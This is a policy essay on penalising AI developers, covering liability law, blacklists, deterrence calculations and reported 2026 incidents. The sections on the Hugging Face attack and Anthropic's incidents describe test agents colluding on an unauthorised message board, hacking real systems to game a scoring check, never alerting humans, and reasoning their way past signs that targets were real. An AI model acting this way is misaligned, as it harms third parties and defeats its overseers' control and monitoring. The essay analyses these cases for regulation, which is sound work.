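Australia's Criminal Code of 1995 lets prosecutors prove a company's fault through its "corporate culture", meaning its attitudes, policies and usual practices. They can show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. At Firm A they might look for earlier unauthorised runs that managers had overlooked, or a bonus scheme that rewarded speed alone. If they found no evidence of this kind, they could not prove fault this way.

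In Britain, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it commits certain crimes for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent them. Parliament introduced this rule for bribery in 2010 and later extended it to helping people evade tax. Since September 2025 it has also covered fraud, but only for large organisations. Under a similar offence for AI, Firm A would have to explain how one engineer could start the run alone.

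| Approach | What the prosecutor must prove | What good controls achieve |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An employee's offence, at work and partly for the firm's benefit | A smaller fine, or no charge |
| Australia | An offence, and a culture that encouraged, tolerated or failed to prevent it | They make the firm's fault harder to prove |
| Britain | An offence for the firm's benefit by someone acting for it | A complete defence, if the firm proves them |

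Australia comes closest to punishing a firm for its character, because its law makes the firm's culture part of the case against it. But even there, someone has to commit an offence first. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, probably because a firm's culture is so hard to prove. In 2024 Australia adopted a British-style offence for foreign bribery, which suggests its government found the British approach more practical.

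The British approach is probably the best model for AI, because a firm knows far more about its own procedures than a prosecutor does. Making people who might go to prison prove their innocence would be a serious matter, but requiring it of a large company is easier to justify, because the company chose its procedures and has the records.

All three systems require a human being or another company to have committed the original crime, so AI agents, which are neither, would create a gap. If Firm B's agents broke into a bank's computers without being told to, prosecutors might not be able to identify anyone whose crime the firm could answer for. An AI statute should therefore make a developer responsible for failing to prevent specified acts by its own AI systems, with the same defence for reasonable procedures.

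### Shareholders, employees and users

A fine reduces the value of the company, so in principle its shareholders pay. That is fair to the extent that they would have shared the profits from breaking the rule, and large shareholders can press managers to follow it. An AI company's shareholders may include its suppliers or a charity. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft, which also sells it computing power, held about 27% and OpenAI's non-profit foundation held about 26%. A $100 million fine would therefore reduce the value of the foundation's stake by about $26 million.

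The company may pass on part of the cost of a fine by cutting staff, and a firm short of cash might start with its safety team. To avoid this, the law professor John Coffee proposed in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) that companies pay in new shares. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has 100 million shares and must issue another 2 million to a public fund. The fund then owns about 2% of the company, worth nearly $1 billion, and the developer still has all its cash. This would suit AI start-ups with enormous valuations and small profits. The fund should sell the shares fairly quickly, though, or the public would have a stake in the success of a firm that its government is supposed to police.

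Some penalties do far more harm to employees than to the people responsible. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs, though few of them had ever worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

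Users also suffer if a regulator switches off a model, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. When the offence is an illegal training run, the regulator can usually spare them by banning the developer from new training for six months but letting it keep selling its older models. That would hurt a firm racing its competitors, but the lawyer who uses one of its models to compare contracts would not notice. Firm B's customers are harder to spare, because the danger is in the service they use.

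Fines achieve nothing if the company has no money. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery, but the firm had already stopped trading and the judge imposed no penalty. A developer could limit its exposure to fines by putting a risky training run in a subsidiary with few assets. The parent company should be liable for the fine if it controlled or financed the run.

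Victims of a very large accident might still go unpaid if the company is bankrupt and its government took proper care, because neither can be made to cover the loss. The ITLOS judges recognised this gap in seabed mining and suggested a trust fund to fill it. Large AI developers could pay into a similar fund, although careful firms would subsidise careless ones unless contributions reflected risk.

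### Officers

Punishing the officer who made the decision avoids much of this collateral damage. If the law forbids the company to reimburse the officer, it cannot pass the cost on to its customers. Lawmakers have to decide how much an officer must have known to be punished. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse in Baltimore. Park had delegated sanitation to others, but he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so.

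British banking rules are fairer to the individual. Each senior manager has defined responsibilities, and regulators must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts for days. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. They had to show that Abarca had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready, but not that he wanted the migration to fail.

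An AI law could likewise require each developer to name one officer responsible for approving training runs and another for monitoring agents. The company might give either job to a junior employee it was willing to lose, so the law should require both officers to sit on the executive committee and have the power to stop a run.

Prosecuting a foreign company's officers can cause a diplomatic crisis. In 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Days later, China detained two Canadians and held them for nearly three years, until Meng went home. A treaty should normally leave prosecution to the officers' own country and penalise a government that refuses to investigate.

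### Chip and cloud suppliers

Suppliers are attractive targets for sanctions because there are few of them and a developer cannot train without them. They also have a lot to lose. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on a US trade blacklist. Employees in China had supplied the university under another name. If only the university could have been punished, Cadence would have had much less reason to check its customers.

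It is less clear how much a supplier should have to find out about its customers. A cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they are renting, but it may not know what the chips are computing, and customers have good reasons to keep that private. It would be reasonable to punish a supplier for failing to identify a large customer, ignoring an obvious warning sign or continuing to serve a developer after an official order to stop. Making suppliers liable for every illegal run on their chips would encourage them to spy on customers or turn away small and unfamiliar ones.

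Suppliers may also be the developer's investors or competitors. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to overlook an illegal run, while one that builds rival models has a reason to report a legal one. The authority should therefore decide when a supplier must cut off a customer, except in an emergency.

### Relocation and dependence

A developer facing heavy penalties at home may leave. Chesterman observes that regulators who act too quickly can drive innovation to more permissive places, citing American stem-cell research, which fell behind after restrictions in 2001. AI companies can move. For example, Manus, an AI agent start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

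A headquarters is much easier to move than a large data centre, so the law should also apply where the chips are and where the developer sells its services. A company with its head office in Singapore, its chips in Malaysia and its customers in Europe would then have to satisfy three governments. The seabed judges had a similar concern when they refused to set a lower standard of care for poorer states, because mining companies might then seek out "sponsoring States of convenience". Small countries that host AI companies could reasonably ask for help with inspections, but a lower standard would attract the firms that most need supervision.

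Penalizing the home state instead of the firm, for example by withdrawing the state's certificate, would also hurt careful developers there. That may be justified when the government refuses to act, but it is hard to justify when the government has already caught and fined the firm.

Some developers may become too useful for their own governments to punish. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a year later they asked a judge to drop the case, and the judge did. Boeing is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, and a conviction could have put its contracts at risk. A government that uses a developer's models to defend its computer networks would face the same temptation to be lenient. It could reduce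 that temptation by keeping a second supplier, which would make the threat of banning the first more believable.

### Blacklisting by name

Governments can avoid many of these legal difficulties by naming a foreign organisation and telling their own companies not to supply it. The main American instrument is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to anyone on it, and officials often refuse. Foreign organisations have no general right to buy American technology, so listing one is usually closer to lawful pressure than to a countermeasure.

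Officials can list an organisation if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, is doing so or poses a significant risk of doing so. The test therefore covers both an organisation's acts and the risk it poses. In 2019 they listed the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, among others, for helping with the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 they added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's armed forces. In March they added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute.

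A committee of officials from several departments can add a name to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listed developer can apply for removal, but there is no action plan for it to complete. If it was listed for helping the army, it may not be able to prove that it has stopped, especially in a country where the army can read its published research.

Judges have occasionally tested the evidence behind such lists. In 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of companies with alleged military links, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. A federal judge blocked the listing, and the Pentagon withdrew it. Officials need much less evidence to list a company for its associations than to prove that it committed a specific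 act.

### The distillation accusations

In September 2026 American agencies named six Chinese developers over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but complained that these companies had used proxies and shared subscriptions to get round geographic restrictions and break the American developers' terms of use.

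They added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the Articles on State Responsibility, awareness alone does not make the conduct China's own, because knowing about conduct is not the same as directing it. Awareness might help show a lack of due diligence, but only if a rule obliged China to stop its companies from breaking foreign firms' terms of use. The advisory therefore gave the United States no clear basis for countermeasures against China, though the United States could still restrict exports, including chips.

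China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. China could take countermeasures in the legal sense only if the American action was itself illegal. Otherwise, it too would be limited to lawful pressure.

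By mid-October the government had not added any firm to the Entity List over the distillation accusations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Months before the accusations, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, but it evidently still developed competitive models.

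American developers acted sooner. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation. Zhou explains that this makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had been using such centres to use Nvidia chips without importing them.

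Both measures seem to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because the American safeguards had improved. The computing rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. But on 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Some of the cost also fell on data centres elsewhere in Asia, which began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

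Anthropic's safeguards mainly hinder people who try to copy its models, so a Chinese developer can avoid most of their effect by not trying to copy them. But the computing rule also restricts Chinese companies that nobody has accused of anything, and Z.AI could not escape it by giving up distillation. If governments want to use a blacklist to enforce AI safety rules, they should state in each entry what the developer did, summarise the evidence and explain what the developer must do to be removed.

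## Deterrence when harm is spread out or has not yet happened

Fines, prosecutions and blacklists usually come after the conduct they punish. If a developer has already caused a catastrophe, punishing it does little except warn other developers. A sanctions regime for AI therefore has to influence developers before anyone is hurt, with penalties large enough to change their decisions.

### Harm that no firm could pay for

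The simplest policy would be to let developers take risks and make them pay for any damage. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when this works. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to take sensible precautions, and it usually understands its own risks better than a regulator does. Courts only have to deal with the few cases that end in harm. But liability works poorly if the firm could not afford to pay, or if its victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who harmed them.

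Suppose a developer worth €50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €1 billion a year. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only €50 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for €200 million a year would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but the developer would lose money by taking it.

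Shavell later compared penalties for harm with penalties for dangerous acts in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). Dangerous acts are far more common than the disasters they cause, so an authority that punishes the acts can use much smaller penalties. In the example, a fine of €200 million for each year without the precaution would be enough if the authority was certain to impose it, and the developer could afford that amount.

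The drawback of stepping in early is that the authority must know beforehand what is dangerous, and will punish some conduct that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell's argument is a good reason to step in early, but it does not settle whether to target acts or governance. Before any harm occurs, a regulator can fine a firm for an illegal training run or for each year it lacks safety controls.

### Many small contributions

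Some harms have too many causes for anyone to trace them to one firm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called these accumulative harms in *Harm to Others* (1984), with air pollution as a leading example. One car's exhaust does no measurable damage, but a million cars can make a city's air unhealthy. Feinberg thought legislatures should decide how much pollution to allow in total and divide that amount among the polluters. Someone who exceeds their share then does wrong even if nobody can connect their exhaust to a particular illness.

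AI developers could add to a common risk in a similar way. One publishes a cheaper training method, another releases a capable model for anyone to download, and a third cuts its testing short to keep up. Even separate risks add up quickly. If 20 developers each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

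A limit on training computation works rather like a pollution permit. But while a gram of soot does the same damage whoever emits it, 10²⁵ FLOP may be much more dangerous at a careless laboratory than at a careful one. A duty to maintain working controls accounts for that difference better. Under either approach, a developer could not excuse itself by arguing that a rival would have done the same.

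### Endangerment

Criminal law already punishes people for creating danger. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, makes it an offence to recklessly put someone at risk of death or serious injury. "Recklessly" means that the person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarded it. Drink-driving laws are simpler to enforce because a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even on an empty road. The legislature has decided that driving in that condition is generally too dangerous.

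A compute limit resembles the alcohol limit for drivers, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Researchers have decades of crash data showing how alcohol affects driving, but no comparable data on how compute affects the risk of harm.

An organisation's condition can also endanger people. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from badly maintained cooling towers. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The case is a good precedent for penalising Firm B, whose unmonitored agents have not yet caused any known harm.

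However, existing offences would rarely be enough for AI. Breaking into a software company's computers does not usually threaten anyone's life, and prosecutors may not find a manager who knew about the risk. Legislators would probably need to create a new offence that covered serious damage to computer systems and allowed courts to fine a company for negligence.

### How large a penalty has to be

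The economist Gary Becker put deterrence into mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest version, a penalty deters an offender who cares only about money if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the offence.

Suppose an illegal training run would earn a developer €2 billion and the developer expects a 20% chance of punishment. To deter the run, the penalty must exceed €2 billion ÷ 0.2 = €10 billion. The EU caps the fine at 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The expected fine is then €120 million, or 6% of the gain. The run would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught.

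Confiscating the gain greatly strengthens deterrence. If the authority makes an offender destroy the illegal model before it earns anything, the offender forgoes the €2 billion and still pays any fine.

| Chance of punishment | Total penalty needed | Fine needed if the offender also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 billion | €18 billion |
| 20% | €10 billion | €8 billion |
| 50% | €4 billion | €2 billion |
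| 80% | €2.5 billion | €0.5 billion |

With confiscation, the European maximum would be enough to deter once the chance of punishment reached about 77%. Inspectors might achieve that for very large training runs, which need conspicuous data centres, but are much less likely to do so for runs at small hidden sites.

Catching more offenders may also work better than the formula suggests. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. His evidence mostly concerns individuals, and companies may calculate more carefully. But managers also know they may have changed jobs by the time the company is fined.

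### Suspending training and denying chips

A regulator that cannot impose an €8 billion fine may be able to impose a comparable loss by suspending the developer's training. Suppose each month without new training costs the developer €1 billion because its competitors catch up. A six-month suspension, the maximum fine and the loss of the illegal model would together cost it €8.6 billion. At a 20% chance of punishment, the expected cost is €1.72 billion, slightly less than the gain. An eight-month suspension would raise the expected cost to €2.12 billion, just enough to outweigh the gain.

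OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop some training and stay in business. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August, and acknowledges significant costs and delays to its research. A compulsory suspension would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would have to check that the developer was not training under another name.

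Denying chips has a similar effect and is easier to enforce against a developer that depends on outside suppliers. It also makes a second offence harder, even if the developer is not deterred. Moonshot expects that losing its overseas computing could double the time between its major releases, which gives some idea of how severe the penalty could be. The threat is weaker against a developer that already owns enough chips for its next training run.

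Both penalties work on firms with little money. A start-up with €100 million in the bank cannot pay a €10 billion fine, but it can be suspended for six months or lose its access to a data centre. More serious breaches should still bring longer suspensions. If every illegal run brought the same suspension, the penalty would not deter a developer that had already decided to break the limit from exceeding it by a factor of ten.

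### Actors who expect a decisive advantage

The penalty needed for deterrence becomes impractically large when a government thinks advanced AI would let it dominate its rivals. Suppose its leaders value that outcome at €10 trillion and think an illegal project has a 5% chance of achieving it. The expected gain is €500 billion. With a 20% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed €2.5 trillion to deter them, which is more than the annual output of most countries.

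The leaders might also expect to escape the penalty if the project succeeded, because nobody would be strong enough to impose it. They would then weigh only the punishment they would face if it failed. Similarly, if a start-up will go bankrupt unless it builds the best model, a fine that would bankrupt it adds little to what it already stands to lose.

Against such actors, the authority has to reduce the chance that the project succeeds, by finding it early and cutting off its chips or electricity. Giving the leaders better information about their rivals may also help. A government that starts an illegal run because it thinks another country is already doing so has little reason to respond to a threatened tariff, but it might respond to inspections showing that the other country has stopped. Some leaders would not need to be deterred if they believed the resulting AI would escape their control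 and kill them too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During tests in 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into real computer systems. The damage was limited, so these cases are a fair test of whether a sanctions regime could act before much worse harm occurred.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get past a check that OpenAI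 had never switched on.

This was an accumulated harm inside a single company. Individual agents made important discoveries, but METR concluded that by pooling their work they reached milestones that none would have reached alone. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. METR searched roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the group. It found none that did.

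The obvious charge is unauthorised access to a computer, but American law requires the access to be intentional. The agents cannot stand trial, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The test instructions limited each agent to a particular weakness in a particular program. A compute limit would not help either if OpenAI had permission to train the models.

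A better candidate is OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. On 26 June agents had gained administrator access to an internal system, and on 4 July their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI's security team investigated, closed the weakness and rebuilt the system. The rebuild also erased an earlier message board. According to METR, OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

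A law could require a developer to get an outside reviewer's approval before resuming such tests after an escape. Resuming without approval would then be a definite, deliberate act, but it would be harder to prove that anyone knew they were breaking the law. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The company's poor internal communication helped to cause the attack and would also give those leaders a defence. The law would therefore have to apply whatever the leaders knew, or penalise the failure to pass on the warning.

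The tests also lacked other precautions. OpenAI had programs that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that giving agents the instructions and software controls used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A duty to monitor dangerous tests would therefore have had a good chance of preventing the attack, and inspectors could have checked beforehand whether the monitors were running.

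Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company and had unusually good access, but their agreement excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR said it knew of no important omissions beyond those it had marked. The investigators worried that their work might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. Penalties would discourage them further. If developers stop volunteering evidence, the chance of punishment falls, and the penalty has to rise to deter them as much as before. This strengthens the earlier case for reporting discounts and a legal right of entry.

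### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported break-ins at three organisations. In September Anthropic added the fourth incident and gave a more critical account of the first three.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
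|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped |
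| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but the partner's misconfigured test environment gave them access. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as developers normally do when measuring a model's capabilities.

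In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in the September assessment and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and to recklessness in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that the models had worked with other agents or tried to conceal anything.

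"Recklessness" here describes a model's behaviour, and a court could not automatically attribute it to the company. Nobody at Anthropic or its partner seems to have intended a break-in. The governance failure came earlier, when neither made sure the tests were isolated. Anthropic also took about seven months to find the January incident. Blaming the partner would not fully excuse Anthropic. British regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer for not checking that a supplier was ready, and an AI law could similarly expect a developer to check a partner's test environment before switching off a model's safeguards.

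A penalty based on harm can depend heavily on luck, as the internal research model's case shows. The model stopped its attack when it recognised that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the original transcript. If the law punished only completed damage, Anthropic's liability would depend on which outcome occurred the first time, even though its decision to run the test in a badly isolated environment would be equally careless either way.

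Legislators could turn this into a rule by banning tests in which a model has internet access but not its hacking safeguards. Inspectors could often prove a breach from network records, without having to prove intent. The rule would need exceptions, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, during which the model took unauthorised actions. The institute is part of the government, which would presumably be responsible for any breach by the institute.

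A rule against a specific act is also easier to write after the accident than before it. In its checks before release, Anthropic had not anticipated a test that looked partly simulated and partly real and had no permitted solution. A general duty to contain dangerous tests would cover failures that nobody had thought to list, but it would also lead to more argument about what the duty required.

### California's suit against OpenAI

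On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Bonta does not have to show that anyone wanted the attack, because the suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The claims rest on two general laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. A court can order a company to end a nuisance, which makes this claim somewhat like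 a civil version of endangerment.

OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other limited material.

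OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had since strengthened. The same problem at other laboratories is a reason to investigate them too, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

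The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report says an internal security alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day. A court would have to resolve this, because a firm has a better defence if its own alarm worked, even late, than if it learned of the attack from the victim.

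The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Misleading statements could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 200,000 violations. The penalty for OpenAI may therefore depend more on how many people read its safety promises than on how dangerous its tests were.

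Bonta's other requests may deter more. He wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders to change its practices. It may be hard to show that a failed internal test earned any profit. But an order to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would give OpenAI a specific duty, and a court could hold the company in contempt for violating it.

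### The planned European investigations

The European Commission is considering similar questions under a law written for AI. Its AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor use of their models.

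Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act requires leading developers to reduce risks including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so the likely charge is a failure to reduce those risks. Such a failure is a governance breach. Because negligence is enough for a fine, the Commission would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-ins.

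The main dispute is whether the AI Act applies to the tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The text of the Act supports both sides. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires developers of high-risk general models to reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But these developers intended to test their models in isolation, and an accidental internet connection is hard to call a real-world test. The Commission's case is stronger for models already on the market. METR attributed about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public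 model, and about 95% to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Act may therefore have the least power over the research model, which did most of the damage.

Timing could be another difficulty. Soares (2026) notes that the duties began to apply in 2025, but that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents happened before then, so the companies could argue that fines for those events would be retroactive punishment. The Commission could avoid most of that argument by charging them with failures that continued after 2 August, or by ordering better containment without a fine.

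Legislators could settle the question for future cases by keeping the exclusion for ordinary research but removing it when large developers test dangerous abilities. A university student's experiment would remain exempt, while a company running thousands of agents trained to hack would have to show that it could contain them.

### Expected harm at Firm A and Firm B

Whether Firm B is more dangerous than Firm A, as the break-ins suggest, depends on what one assumes about larger models. Suppose a serious accident would cost €100 billion. Firm A's good controls keep the yearly chance of one from its unapproved model to 1 in 10,000, so its expected harm is €10 million. Firm B's unmonitored agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, for an expected harm of €100 million, and a 5% chance of a smaller break-in costing €200 million, which adds €10 million. Firm B's expected harm is then eleven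 times Firm A's.

If Firm A's larger model could cause a €10 trillion catastrophe and Firm B's models could not, then at the same 1 in 10,000 chance, Firm A's expected harm rises to €1 billion, about nine times Firm B's. Nobody can confidently say which assumption is closer to the truth, so leaving either firm unpunished would be unwise.

If sanctions applied only after harm occurred, neither firm would be punished yet. A ban on unapproved training would catch only Firm A, and a governance duty with a spending trigger would probably catch only Firm B. The regime therefore needs both rules, with penalties that reflect the chance of detecting each breach.

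| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | €200 million from starting early | €30 million a year saved on monitoring |
| Chance of punishment | 90% | 10% |
| Penalty needed | €222 million | €300 million |

Firm B gains much less from its breach, but deterring it takes the larger penalty because it is much less likely to be caught. Under the American-style formula discussed earlier, its fine would be $72 million at most, which is far too little at these odds. If yearly audits raised the chance of punishment to 50%, a penalty of just over €60 million would be enough. For governance failures, better inspection may therefore be a more realistic deterrent than a very large fine.

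## What past sanctions achieved

The calculations above assume that governments and firms obey a rule once breaking it does them more harm than good, but real targets have often held out beyond that point. Researchers have spent decades counting which sanctions worked, and some of their results distinguish demands to change a policy from demands to change the government itself.

### Changing a policy or changing a regime

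The best-known count of successful sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007). They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and split some of them to get 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and called a result of 9 or more a success. A case therefore counts as a failure if the government got everything it wanted with little help from sanctions (4 × 2 = 8), but as a success if it got part of what it wanted with real help from them (3 × 3 = 9).

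| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change, such as giving up territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

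This is weaker evidence for penalising acts than it first appears, because the last three goals don't require a new government either. Counting them with the modest goals gives a success rate of 36% (45 of 124 observations), barely better than the 31% for regime change. The size of the demand seems to matter more than its type. A government that expects AI to determine its place in the world would see an order to abandon its largest training run as a very big demand, however precisely a treaty defined the run.

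Regime-change sanctions are also a poor guide to whether sanctions can improve supervision. Most of them aimed to bring down a leader or make an autocrat hold elections. Asking a country to set up an office for AI incident reports is much closer to a modest policy change.

The advantage of modest demands also depends on who receives them.

| Relations before the sanctions | Modest policy change | Regime change |
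|---|---|---|
| Cordial | 50% | 46% |
| Neutral | 68% | 22% |
| Antagonistic | 13% | 15% |

Small demands did no better than large ones against adversaries. Some of these groups are tiny, though, and the 13% success rate is probably one success in eight cases. Modest demands did do better against autocracies, succeeding 39% of the time, compared with only 23% for regime change. China is both an autocracy and an American rival, so it's unclear from these data whether modest demands would work better against it.

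A later update extended the count to 224 episodes. Hufbauer reports in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that sanctions begun between 1970 and 2014 achieved modest goals in 16 of 35 episodes (46%) and regime change in 22 of 73 (30%). The gap was similar before 1970, when sanctions achieved modest goals in 7 of 11 episodes and regime change in 7 of 17.

### Pape's recount

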